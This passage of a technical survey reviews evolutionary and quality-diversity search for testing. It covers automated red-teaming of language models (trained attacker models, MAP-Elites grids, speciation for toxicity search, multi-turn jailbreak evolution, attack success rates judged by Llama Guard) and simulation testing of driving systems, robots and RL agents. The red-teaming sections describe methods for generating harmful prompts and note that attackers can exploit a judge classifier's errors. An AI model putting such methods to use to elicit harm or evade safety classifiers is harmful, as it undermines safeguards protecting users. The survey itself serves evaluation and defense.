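where r is the harm score from Llama Guard and the two probabilities, which come from judge models, measure whether the attack belongs in the requested cell. An attack with a harm score of 0.9 and a certain category earns only 0.09 if the style judge gives it a 10% chance of having the right style. A MAP-Elites grid stores good attacks from every cell, and the attackers also train on these.

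The main measure was the QD-score, the sum of the best harm score in each cell. On Llama 3.1 8B, the specialized attackers reached 102.2 after 5,000 training steps. GFlowNets, an earlier method that trains one attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, reached 80.2. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the mean harm score per filled cell, which separates harm from coverage. Each table entry gives the share of the grid filled, followed by this mean.

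| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized attackers | 96%, 0.69 | 98%, 0.62 | 98%, 0.86 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 0.70 | 75%, 0.67 | 80%, 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning on requested cells | 75%, 0.55 | 83%, 0.52 | 82%, 0.80 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 0.52 | 66%, 0.52 | 46%, 0.85 |

The specialized attackers improve on GFlowNets almost entirely in coverage. On Llama and Gemma, their attacks were no more harmful on average. Part of the coverage comes from telling an attacker which cell to aim for, since fine-tuning with that instruction, before any reinforcement learning, filled at least as much of the grid as GFlowNets did. The number of attackers had a modest effect; on Gemma, raising it from two to eight increased the QD-score from 91.3 to 99.6.

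The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair because Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers started from prompts that another attack method had already improved. Its low coverage is still informative, because judge models decided which cell each prompt belonged to in this experiment, whereas the original study recorded each prompt under the style the mutator had been asked for.

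Wang and colleagues checked the style labels by having a different model, Qwen3.6-35B, reassign them. The specialized attackers still led, with a QD-score on Llama of 96.2 against 71.7 for GFlowNets. But the check reused the original harm scores, which came from Llama Guard, the same model that supplied the training reward. It therefore could not show whether the attackers had learned to exploit Llama Guard's mistakes.

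### Species in place of a grid

A grid needs categories chosen in advance. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, let groups form from the prompts instead. Each group, or species, has its most successful prompt as leader. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader, and otherwise waits in a reserve pool. The distance between two prompts is

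0.7 × difference in meaning + 0.3 × difference in the answers' toxicity profiles,

where a language model's numerical representation of the text supplies the meaning and Google's Perspective API supplies the profiles. A species holds at most 25 prompts, and the search stops breeding from it after seven generations without progress.

Shelar and Desell ran the search five times for 50 generations against Llama 3.1 8B, with and without species. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest toxicity was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The median of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The 95th percentile was about 0.3 either way, so species made no difference to more typical results. They also report that species differed in their toxicity, but the distance formula already includes toxicity, so some difference is built in.

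Shelar and Desell ran a larger test on the same target in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026). They gave every version of the search 2,000 evaluations and ran each ten times, with OpenAI's moderation model as the judge. They compared two similarity measures and two grouping rules. One similarity measure compares the prompts' meanings, and the other tests whether each prompt logically implies the other. One grouping rule compares each prompt with a leader, as before. The other, incremental DBSCAN, links neighbors into chains, so two prompts can share a species if a series of intermediate prompts connects them.

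The outcome was the mean score of each run's 50 best prompts. The median across runs was 0.80 for chains with either similarity measure, 0.69 and 0.63 for leaders, and 0.60 for a search without species. Results varied widely between runs. The estimated advantage of chains over leaders was 0.050 when the search compared meanings (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 when it used implication (−0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that chains are better than leaders.

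The groups depend heavily on the similarity measure. On a fixed set of 3,139 prompts, chains based on meaning put 1.7% of the grouped prompts in a species on the wrong topic. Chains based on implication left 39% of the prompts ungrouped and put 81% of the rest in a species on the wrong topic, because nearly all the grouped prompts ended up in a single species. In the live runs, the implication version had a median of two species, yet it tied for the highest score. The number of species is therefore a poor measure of both success and diversity.

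Neither study compared species with a MAP-Elites grid, so it is still unclear which works better. A fixed grid is better for comparing model versions, because a tester can run the same 100 cells against each version and see which categories differ, whereas species differ from run to run. A tester who suspects that the categories are incomplete has more reason to try species, which can form around a kind of attack that nobody thought to list, although the starting prompts still limit what the search is likely to reach.

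Both also have the weakness that they mostly sort prompts by wording or topic rather than by what the target model does. *T-MAP* (2026), which used MAP-Elites against language-model agents that operate software tools, counted the distinct sequences of tool calls that its attacks produced. It warned that grid coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity. One method it compared had broad coverage, but most of that method's archive consisted of partial or weak successes.

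### From success rate to risk

A success rate of 92% means that the best prompt found by a long search works in 92% of cells, not that 92% of attacks work. A longer search can raise the rate without any change in the model. Rainbow Teaming generated at least 300 drafts per cell. If a tester made 300 independent attempts per cell, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, about 26% of cells would end up with a working prompt (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). With 3,000 attempts per cell, the figure would be about 95% for the same model. Success rates are therefore comparable only between searches of similar length, and they are a poor measure of how often an ordinary user will receive a harmful answer.

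Measured success rates also depend on the judge, more in some tasks than in others. Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming on 100 specific harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Llama Guard counted successes on 41 of them, but the benchmark's classifier counted only 7 for the same prompts. In a cybersecurity test, an automated evaluator rated every archived prompt a success, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%.

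People agreed more with the automated judges on the general safety grid. Four of the researchers labeled 100 answers from the archives. Their figures imply that they confirmed about 89% of the answers GPT-4 had flagged and 81% of those Llama Guard had flagged, far more than the 22% that people confirmed in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. One likely reason is that GPT-4 played no part in the search, so the search could not select for its mistakes.

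Even a correct verdict may reveal little about how severe the harm is. The instructions for GPT-4 defined "unsafe" to include language that someone might consider offensive or inappropriate, so an insult can count as much as usable help with a crime. Definitions of success also differ. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) counts a harmful answer as a success even if it is unrelated to the request, and separately reports how often the model did not refuse.

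The attack success rate also depends on how the target is configured. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2-chat 7B a system prompt that stressed safety, the rate fell from 92% to 51% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 74% as judged by Llama Guard. The system prompt also made the model refuse some harmless questions. A rate measured on a bare model may therefore overstate the risk from a product with more safeguards.

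Transfer is a better sign of a general weakness, because a prompt that works on several models does not exploit a quirk of one. On average, Rainbow Teaming's prompts were about half as successful on other models as on the one they evolved against, but this varied widely. Prompts evolved against Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral 7B and 66% on GPT-4o. Prompts evolved against Mistral succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral itself and 1% on Llama 2. These figures count a prompt as successful if any of four answers was unsafe. Prompts evolved against a weak model can therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is, so developers need to run a new search against each model.

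Duplicates inflate the count of weaknesses. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that rejects prompts too similar to their parents, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. Fixing one weakness might then stop the attacks in much of the grid. Species did not prevent duplication either. In Shelar and Desell's implication-based chains, 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts in the top score band descended from a single starting prompt. To count separate problems, a developer has to group the failures by cause, which none of these studies did.

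Most of the targets were small or old when the studies appeared. Shelar and Desell were still testing Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, in November 2026. Wang and colleagues developed their prompts against Gemma 2 9B, then tried them on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, where they did better than the prompts from competing methods.

*EvoFlint* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It evolves strategies for attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. Its mean success rate across four models was 72.1%, against 44.0% for the best earlier method. It used GPT-4o as the only judge and did not test how much the ranking depends on that choice, but a gap of this size makes it unlikely that evolutionary attacks work only on older models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that safety did not improve steadily from one generation of Google's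 Gemma models to the next, so a tester cannot assume that each new model is harder to attack than the last.

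## Simulation tests of driving systems, robots and learned policies

A car or robot fails over a series of actions rather than in a single answer, as a language model does. Each action changes what the system sees next, so a small steering error can grow until the car leaves its lane. Testers therefore run the whole system in a simulator and use an evolutionary algorithm to choose the test conditions.

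### From a simulated run to a score

A simulation test starts from scenario parameters, which describe the road, the weather and the movements of other road users. The simulator then advances in small time steps. At each step it sends the driving system a camera image or other sensor data, applies the system's steering and braking commands, and moves everything else. The test produces a log of positions and speeds.

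Safety measures are numbers computed from that log. Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 20 m closing at 10 m/s gives 2 s. Lane deviation is the car's distance from the center of its lane. Time to failure is how long the car drives before it crashes or leaves the road.

Time to collision and lane deviation have a value at every time step, but a search needs one value per run, so a tester has to condense each series into a single number. Averaging can hide a brief swerve. Suppose a car stays 0.1 m from the lane center during a 30-second run, except for two seconds when it is 1.5 m away. The average deviation is 0.19 m, which looks like normal driving, while the maximum of 1.5 m reveals the swerve.

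The tester turns each condensed measure into an objective by choosing whether to minimize or maximize it, for example minimizing time to collision and maximizing lane deviation. Adding the objectives together would require deciding how many meters of deviation are as bad as one second less before a collision, a decision that multi-objective search avoids.

### NSGA-II on a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the car, and the genome consists of the car's speed, the moment the pedestrian steps out and the density of the fog. The tester wants to minimize the smallest gap between car and pedestrian and maximize the largest lane deviation. The search keeps four tests per generation and has just bred four more, making a pool of eight.

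| Test | Smallest gap | Largest lane deviation | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 1 | unlimited |
| B | 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 1 | 0.57 |
| C | 1.2 m | 0.6 m | 1 | 0.73 |
| D | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 1 | 1.43 |
| E | 3.5 m | 1.4 m | 1 | unlimited |
| F | 2.2 m | 0.7 m | 2 | not needed |
| G | 3.0 m | 0.8 m | 2 | not needed |
| H | 4.0 m | 0.3 m | 3 | not needed |

Test D dominates F and G, because in D the car came closer to the pedestrian and strayed further from its lane. F dominates H. No test dominates A, B, C, D or E, so these five make up the first front.

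Only four of these five can stay, so the one with the smallest crowding distance drops out. That distance is the gap between a test's two neighbors, divided by the range of the whole front and added up over the objectives. The neighbors of B are A and C, which gives

(1.2 − 0.5)/3.0 + (0.6 − 0.2)/1.2 = 0.57.

NSGA-II always keeps A and E because they are at the ends of the front. It discards B, although the car came within 0.8 m of the pedestrian, because A and C are similar tests. To choose a parent, it picks two survivors at random and takes the one from the better front. If both are from the same front, it takes the one farther from its neighbours.

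Test E survives even though the car never came within 3.5 m of the pedestrian. Keeping it is useful if a 1.4 m swerve is itself dangerous. The ranking doesn't show whether the car failed any of the eight tests, so the tester needs a separate rule for failure, such as contact with the pedestrian or a wheel over the line.

Ranking by dominance becomes less informative as objectives are added. If the objectives are unrelated, the chance that one of two random tests dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives but only 1/8 with four. Most of the pool can then land in the first front, so selection depends mainly on crowding distance.

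### Latent behavior and the boundary of failure

All these measures assume that the tester knows what a failure looks like. Goldsby and Cheng avoided that assumption in their 2010 study of a robot and a car's door locks by evolving logical statements about what each design does over time. They used novelty search to make the statements cover different parts of the design's behavior. An engineer could then read the statements and pick out behavior that nobody had asked for.

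Later tools searched for the boundary between passing and failing. DeepJanus, which Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella published in 2020, evolves pairs of similar inputs, such as two nearly identical roads for a lane-keeping system, in which the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. The system is unreliable if the boundary runs through ordinary, gently curving roads, but if it runs only through contorted ones, the failures may lie outside normal use. In 2021, DeepHyperion used MAP-Elites to sort inputs by interpretable features, such as the number of turns in a road, so that engineers could see which combinations of features cause failures.

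### Difficult roads and degraded images

Some failures occur only when a difficult road is combined with a poor camera image. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) presents a tool that searches for such combinations. Its genome encodes the road's number of turns and average curvature, and the type and intensity of the image perturbation. The perturbations include sensor noise, blur, fog and raindrops that slide down the lens.

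Three people set the maximum intensity of the perturbations that do not change over time. They strengthened each one until a person could no longer tell from the image how to drive, then set the limit just below that point. So when one of these perturbations made the driving system fail, a human could still have driven using the same image.

Types of perturbation have no natural order, so a mutation from "fog" to "blur" is a jump rather than a small step. Leonhard and colleagues created an order by ranking 49 perturbations by how badly each affected DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. The ranking took 2,450 runs, which tested each perturbation at five intensities on ten roads. Another driving system might be sensitive to different perturbations, in which case this order would guide the search less well.

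The search has four objectives: the average lane deviation, the maximum lane deviation, the time to failure and an indicator of critical outcomes such as timeouts and unfinished drives. It maximizes the first three. Maximizing the time to failure favors tests in which the car drives for a while before failing, whereas a tester looking for the quickest failures would minimize it.

By default, the tool runs a variant of NSGA-II with a population of 75 for 50 generations. That is 3,750 simulations if each generation adds 75 tests, but the paper gives a maximum of 7,500. At 30 seconds per simulation, these totals equal about 31 and 63 hours of simulated driving. The paper describes the tool but does not report how many failures the search found or how it compares with other methods.

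### Comparing two versions of a driving system

A developer who retrains a driving system needs to know what the update changed. Differential testing can help show this by running two versions of the system on the same test. Metamorphic testing checks how the car's behavior differs between two related scenes, which is often easier to specify than the correct behavior in a single scene. For example, the car should slow down if rain starts or a pedestrian appears ahead.

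Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, combine the two in a method called CoCoMagic. If E measures how far a version violates the expected relation, the fitness of a test is

|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|.

The fitness is zero when both versions obey the relation or violate it equally. In one test, the search added rain and a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The old version slowed to a stop. The new version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, a violation of 1.14, so the fitness was also 1.14. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the search also returns cases in which the update improved the car's behavior, and an engineer has to separate these from the cases in which it made the behavior worse.

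CoCoMagic cooperatively evolves two populations, one of driving scenes and one of changes to apply to them. Each test combines one member of each population, and a member's fitness is the best result it achieves with any partner. The search penalizes scenes that differ too much from previously recorded ones.

The experiment used the CARLA driving simulator and two versions of InterFuser, a system that drives from camera and laser data. One version was the original, and the other was retrained on newly collected data. Each method had ten runs of up to 500 simulations, and each simulation took about two minutes. When a violation exceeded 0.2, Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran the test twice more and used the median to limit the effect of random variation in the simulator.

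The average fitness was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm with one population of complete tests. With moderate requirements for severity and for difference between tests, CoCoMagic also found nearly twice as many distinct cases as either of the other methods. The ordinary algorithm found more than CoCoMagic only when the tests had to be very different from one another and could be less severe.

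To make the tests more realistic, the search started from recorded scenes and penalized departures from them. This made the tests 47% closer to those scenes than using neither measure, but it reduced the number of distinct cases by 34% and the average fitness by 35%. The recorded scenes came from earlier runs in CARLA, so similarity to them does not show that a test resembles real traffic.

Results like these are hard to compare across studies because research groups use different simulators and scenario descriptions. Two earlier testing tools, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, were built on a simulator that its developer has since discontinued. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) offers a common framework for CARLA. It standardizes how a scenario specifies the routes and start times of vehicles and pedestrians, the positions of obstacles, the section of the map, the weather and the timing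 of traffic lights. A lane change, for example, is described as a list of points that a vehicle must pass through.

Drivora connects 12 driving systems and five testing methods through common interfaces. It can run many simulations in parallel, and throughput rises almost in proportion to their number. In one demonstration, a driving system based on a vision-language model stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. In another, three cars controlled by the same system blocked one another, a failure that tests with only one automated car could not reveal. Cheng and colleagues present these as examples and have not yet used the framework to compare the testing methods.

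### Robots that share control with a person

When a person helps control the robot, a tester has to vary the person's behavior as well as the scene. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested a robot arm that a user guides with a joystick toward one of several bottles. The robot infers which bottle the user wants and moves toward it on its own.

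The genome contained the positions of the bottles and five sideways deviations in the user's path. Fitness was the time the robot took to reach the correct bottle, up to a limit of 10 s. MAP-Elites looked for slow cases at every combination of two descriptors, the distance between the bottles and the amount of error in the user's path. A search for only the slowest case would tend to produce a user who steers the wrong way throughout.

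With two bottles and 10,000 simulations per run, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the grid, random sampling 48% and CMA-ES 39%. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method designed to find a single best solution by repeatedly shifting and reshaping the distribution from which it draws candidates. Dividing the total time by the number of filled cells gives an average of 7.6 s for CMA-ES, 7.1 s for MAP-Elites and 6.4 s for random sampling. CMA-ES therefore found slightly slower cases on average but filled fewer cells.

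The most useful failure that Fontaine and Nikolaidis found involved an almost perfect simulated user. When one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the first bottle on its way to the second and stayed there. They traced this to the robot's cost function, which dropped near any bottle and made the robot overestimate the probability that it had found the right one. Removing that part of the function fixed the problem. They also reproduced some of the failures on a real robot with a real joystick. A real user could have freed the simulated robot by pushing the joystick all the way, so the 10-second failures partly reflect how the simulated user eased off near each point on its path.

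Neither descriptor measured whether the bottles were lined up. The search found the failure because bottle positions were part of the genome. The researchers understood it only by replaying cases where the user made almost no errors, and they suggest adding alignment as a descriptor in a later search.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, and the agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced STARLA, which evolves whole episodes, meaning sequences of states and the actions the agent took in them. Crossover joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where the agent gives each available action about the same value in both. Mutation slightly alters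 one state and lets the agent continue from there.

STARLA has three objectives: a low reward, a high probability of failure predicted by a separate model, and low certainty about which action to take. Reward alone is not enough because an unsafe action can earn a high reward, as when a car arrives sooner by ignoring stop signs.

The tests used two standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and a failure means the cart runs off its track. In Mountain Car, an agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley, and a failure means the car crosses the left edge. With 6,941 Cart-Pole episodes, STARLA found 2,861 failures and random testing found 2,291. With 4,448 Mountain Car episodes, STARLA found 657 and random testing found 591.

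These agents failed in 33% and 13% of random episodes, so the experiment is weak evidence about finding rare failures. The counts also include repeated examples of the same weakness. STARLA has a further advantage because, unlike the random tests, it can change what the agent observes. Crossover can produce episodes that the agent would not follow, and if the agent departs from one during the final check, the tester replaces the agent's observation with the state recorded in the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by arguing that the two states are similar and real sensors are imprecise. Even so, some of STARLA's failures may depend on a slightly false observation.

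Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for weaknesses in a much stronger agent, TiZero, which had learned to play simulated 11-a-side football over 45 days of training. Their method, MADRID, evolves the starting positions of the players and the ball.

Counting goals against TiZero would mostly find positions that no team could defend. MADRID therefore scores regret, the amount by which another policy does better than TiZero from the same position. Both play against TiZero, and a result is worth 1 for scoring first, 0 for no goal and −1 for conceding:

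regret = result of the other policy − result of TiZero.

The grid had 8,160 cells, one for each combination of the ball's position (160 areas of the field) and comparison policy (51 in total). The policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs supplied with the game. A run of 5,000 rounds took about 8.5 days.

From random positions, TiZero's average regret was slightly below zero because it was better than the comparison policies. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. A version of MADRID that kept the grid but drew every new position from scratch did about as well at first and then fell behind, which suggests that reusing earlier positions helped.

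Videos of the matches showed that TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle slow-moving opponents. Its other faults were always sprinting and defending by blocking opponents instead of trying to take the ball.

Chance inflates some of the regret scores. Samvelyan and colleagues averaged four matches per position, and the grid keeps the highest score in each cell. Suppose TiZero and another policy each score half the time from a position and never concede, so the true regret is zero. There is still a 1 in 256 chance that the other policy scores in all four matches and TiZero scores in none. Among 5,000 such positions, about 20 would have a measured regret of 1. Repeating the matches for the final positions would correct these scores. Mistakes that recur in many positions, such as the offside passes, are unlikely to be due to chance.

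### Cheaper tests and training on failures

Running the simulator usually takes more computing time than any other part of these searches, and surrogate models can reduce that time. Earlier surrogates, such as INDAGO's, predict from a scenario's parameters whether the agent will fail. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on the agent's training records to predict the whole episode step by step. For each candidate scenario, the model generates several imagined episodes, and *DreamTest* weights the predicted chance of failure at each step by the chance that the episode ends there. For example, if an episode has a 30% chance of ending early, with a 90% chance of failure if it does and 10% if it doesn't, its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. *DreamTest* then runs only the most promising scenarios in the real simulator.

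With the same number of simulator runs, the best combination of DreamTest and a search algorithm found more new failures than the best combination using an earlier predictor. It found 29% more for a parking agent, 22% more for a walking humanoid and 79% more for a small self-driving car.

Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier studies had counted failures. Training records show how the agent performed at the time, but it may have improved since. When they reran 4,547 parking scenarios with the finished agent, it passed 71 that had been recorded as failures and failed 20 that had been recorded as passes, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. They therefore relabeled scenarios with the finished agent and did not count failures that a search had copied from the records.

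Researchers can also use failures to improve the system. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that determine the positions of objects, the camera and the lighting, and some of the colors. If a change would contradict the instruction, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, Q-DEG makes the smallest correction needed for the scene to match the instruction again.

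Q-DEG runs the robot four times in each scene. A scene scores 0.75 if the robot fails three times, but zero if it fails all four, because the task may be impossible in that scene. This rule also provides training data, since every scene that scores above zero has at least one successful run. Q-DEG uses the model's internal activity at the start of the task, reduced to two numbers, as the scene's descriptor, so scenes count as different if the model represents them differently.

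Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own shortest success in each difficult scene. In simulation, the three fine-tuned models were more robust to unfamiliar difficult scenes than the originals, and more robust than models trained on scenes found by random sampling or by searching only for high failure rates. The added robustness also helped the models transfer to a real robot.

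## Studies of whether evolved tests are valid and worth their cost

Researchers who introduce a testing tool usually report that it outperforms others, but they also choose the tools to compare it with, the simulator and the definition of a failure. Other studies evaluate the tools by giving several methods the same budget, asking people to judge the tests, or rerunning the failures in a second simulator.

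### Comparisons on an equal budget

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) gave random testing and five other methods 12 hours each on three trained agents, and repeated every run five times. One agent drove the car in Mountain Car, one controlled a two-legged walking robot, and one drove in CARLA. The agents failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests, respectively. Two of the methods, MDPFuzz and QDFuzz, resemble evolutionary search. MDPFuzz mutates earlier tests and does little other computation, while QDFuzz uses quality-diversity search. Each table entry gives the average number of failures and, in brackets, the number of clusters they formed when grouped by the agent's behavior.

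| Agent | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5,731 (2.0) | 5,861 (2.0) | 5,455 (2.0) |
| Walking robot | 8,026 (15.8) | 11,945 (13.0) | 7,330 (16.4) |
| Driving in CARLA | 157 (6.2) | 291 (2.0) | 195 (4.2) |

QDFuzz found fewer failures than random testing on the walking robot because it was slow. About 5.6% of its tests exposed a failure, compared with 1.8% for random testing, but it ran only 132,000 tests in the time that random testing ran 445,000. In CARLA, the simulator takes nearly all the time, so both methods ran a little over 2,000 tests, and QDFuzz found 24% more failures. That lead is uncertain because QDFuzz's failure count varied between runs with a standard deviation of 68% of the mean. The other three methods, which spend more computation on choosing tests, found far fewer failures than random testing on the first two agents.

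These counts include many near-repeats because Kang and colleagues treated two failures as different if either the starting point or the path differed. The clusters partly correct for this. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds of failure.

*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) offers an explanation for this kind of clustering. Suppose a self-parking car fails a test if it comes within 1 m of a pedestrian while moving faster than 1 m/s. On a plot of distance against speed, the failures fill an area, but the Pareto front is only a curve along its edge. A test where the car comes within 0.5 m at 2 m/s is a failure, but one at 0.4 m and 3 m/s dominates it because the car is closer and faster. A search such as NSGA-II therefore tends to discard the first test, even if that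 failure has a different cause.

They tested the argument on an industrial valet-parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits. For the parking system, they ran a grid of 15,625 tests, which took about 43 hours and gave a map of 558 failures. They then ran NSGA-II and random search ten times each, with 2,000 tests per run. For each run, they measured the average distance from each failure on the map to the nearest failure the search had found. It was 0.23 for NSGA-II and 0.07 for random search, and every random run did better than every NSGA-II run. Adding a novelty objective and fresh random candidates reduced NSGA-II's distance to 0.15. Random search also covered the digit classifier's failures better than NSGA-II did.

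NSGA-II still found more failures. In one pair of runs, it found 429 and random search found 89, but the 89 were more spread out. Under the strictest definition of failure, which only 0.4% of the grid met, NSGA-II found 111 and random search found 10, and the difference in coverage was no longer statistically significant. Random search did well because failures were fairly common. If only one test in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would have about a 2% chance of finding any failure. The parking tests also had just three parameters, and a reference map like this one becomes impractical with many more.

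Pareto search has a clearer advantage when the goal is to recover the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of image perturbations that harm a system's performance most while changing the image least. It scored each search method by the share of the true front recovered, averaged over the course of the search. On a broad front, Pareto search scored 0.704, greedy search 0.557 and random search 0.510. This is consistent with the parking result, which concerned the different task of covering all the failures.

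Comparisons between reinforcement learning and other test methods can depend heavily on how collisions are detected. In 2023 Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, which combines reinforcement learning with many-objective search, beat both random testing and ordinary search on TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and laser data. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with random testing, running each method 20 times for four hours on each of three routes. They found that the original software had used a different rule for each method. It counted a collision for MORLOT whenever the simulator's collision sensor gave a signal, but for random testing only when the calculated distance between the two objects reached zero. In many real collisions that distance stayed slightly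 above zero, so they were not counted for random testing.

Random testing averaged 1.7 violations on the straight route under the old rule and 6.2 with the sensor, compared with 6.15 for MORLOT. Random testing and MORLOT were statistically indistinguishable on all three routes. Giamattei and colleagues then built a simpler learning agent that looked only for collisions with the vehicle in front. It found about twice as many collisions as random testing on two routes but fewer on the left turn, where its reward for getting close to the car led it into positions that seldom caused a crash. The replication did not rerun the evolutionary baseline, so it does not show how evolution compares with either method.

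None of these four studies included a gradient method. Using one on a driving test would require a simulator that can calculate how each small change affects the outcome.

Tool competitions also compare tools under equal conditions. The workshop on search-based and fuzz testing (SBFT) has run one where tools design roads to make a simulated car leave its lane. For *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran 1,000 random tests from this competition ten times each, and only nine changed between pass and fail. Failure counts in the competition should therefore be repeatable. But each test uses a single-lane road with no other vehicles or changes in weather, so a high rank is weak evidence that a tool would do well at testing cars in traffic.

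### Human checks of generated images

An image classifier's error counts as a failure only if the test image still matches its label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked whether this was true of images from five test generators, including their own evolutionary tool, DeepJanus. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten fives and another 100 from photographs of house numbers showing a five. Each image went to two of 220 people recruited online, who chose the digit it showed or said that it showed none.

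An image was valid if people could recognize a digit in it, and a true failure only if that digit was still a five. The table gives the number of confirmed failures in each set of 100, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | How it changes the image | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus | evolves the curves that form the digit | 89 | 4 |
| DLFuzz | adds noise to the pixels | 98 | 35 |
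| DeepXplore | changes the lighting or covers small areas | 69 | 41 |
| Sinvad | alters the input of an image-generating model | 56 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | alters the early layers of an image-generating model | 50 | 28 |

All five tools tie at 100 by raw count, but after the human check DeepJanus comes second on handwritten digits and last on house numbers. DeepJanus draws digits as curves, a method designed for handwriting, and on house numbers it produced black-and-white outlines. People recognized a digit in 46 of these, but usually a digit other than five.

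The confirmed counts may be too low, because Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two people disagreed about validity, as they did on 24 of DeepJanus's house numbers. The test used only one digit, and it set no time limit, so it doesn't show how much computing time the tools need. It also doesn't show that evolution in general changes labels more than other methods, since the result depends heavily on how a tool represents an image.

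Automated checks reduce the work but miss some of these problems. Riccio and Tonella tried two neural networks that judge whether an image resembles the training data, and found that they matched the human verdict on validity 78% of the time. The networks rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, though people could read many of them. They accepted all 20 of Sinvad's altered pizza photographs, while people agreed with each other on only ten and rejected four of those. A validity check also cannot detect that an image's label has changed, because a clear picture of a three is a valid digit even if it started as a different one.

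In a simulator, the equivalent of an invalid image is a situation that no driver could handle. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a separately trained agent completed the same test. This removes impossible tests, but it also removes possible ones that both agents fail, and in CARLA the second agent failed 2.5% of random tests. Requiring tests to be realistic also lowers the number of failures counted, as it did for CoCoMagic, so a lower count can mean a better set of tests.

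### Flaky simulators

A test is flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another with no change to the test or the system. Amini and colleagues also ran random tests in four settings richer than the competition roads, repeating each test ten times. They used 1,000 tests in three of the settings and 100 in the slowest, and checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance. Depending on the requirement, the pass/fail result changed between runs in up to 6% of tests for the modular driving system Pylot, 16% for the CARLA simulator's built-in driver, 40% for TransFuser and 74% for the BeamNG simulator's built-in driver.

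This makes a failure count depend on how often the tester runs each test. If a test fails on 20% of runs, ten runs have an 89% chance of exposing the failure. In BeamNG, one run of each test caught 240 lane violations per 1,000 tests, while ten runs caught 669. In Pylot, the corresponding counts for violating the safe distance from other vehicles were 19 and 66. The comparison shows how unstable the counts are, but it doesn't show that repeating tests is the best use of a budget, because the repeated runs required ten times as much simulation.

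Some researchers discard flaky tests, which give inconsistent results when repeated. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. Amini and colleagues advise examining such tests before discarding them. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the road disappeared from under the car. The others showed behavior such as swerving for no clear reason or failing to move off when the light turned green, which may well come from an intermittent fault in the driving system.

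To reduce reruns, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers reached F1-scores of 82% to 96%, a measure that accounts for both missed flaky tests and false alarms. A tester can then rerun only the tests predicted to be flaky.

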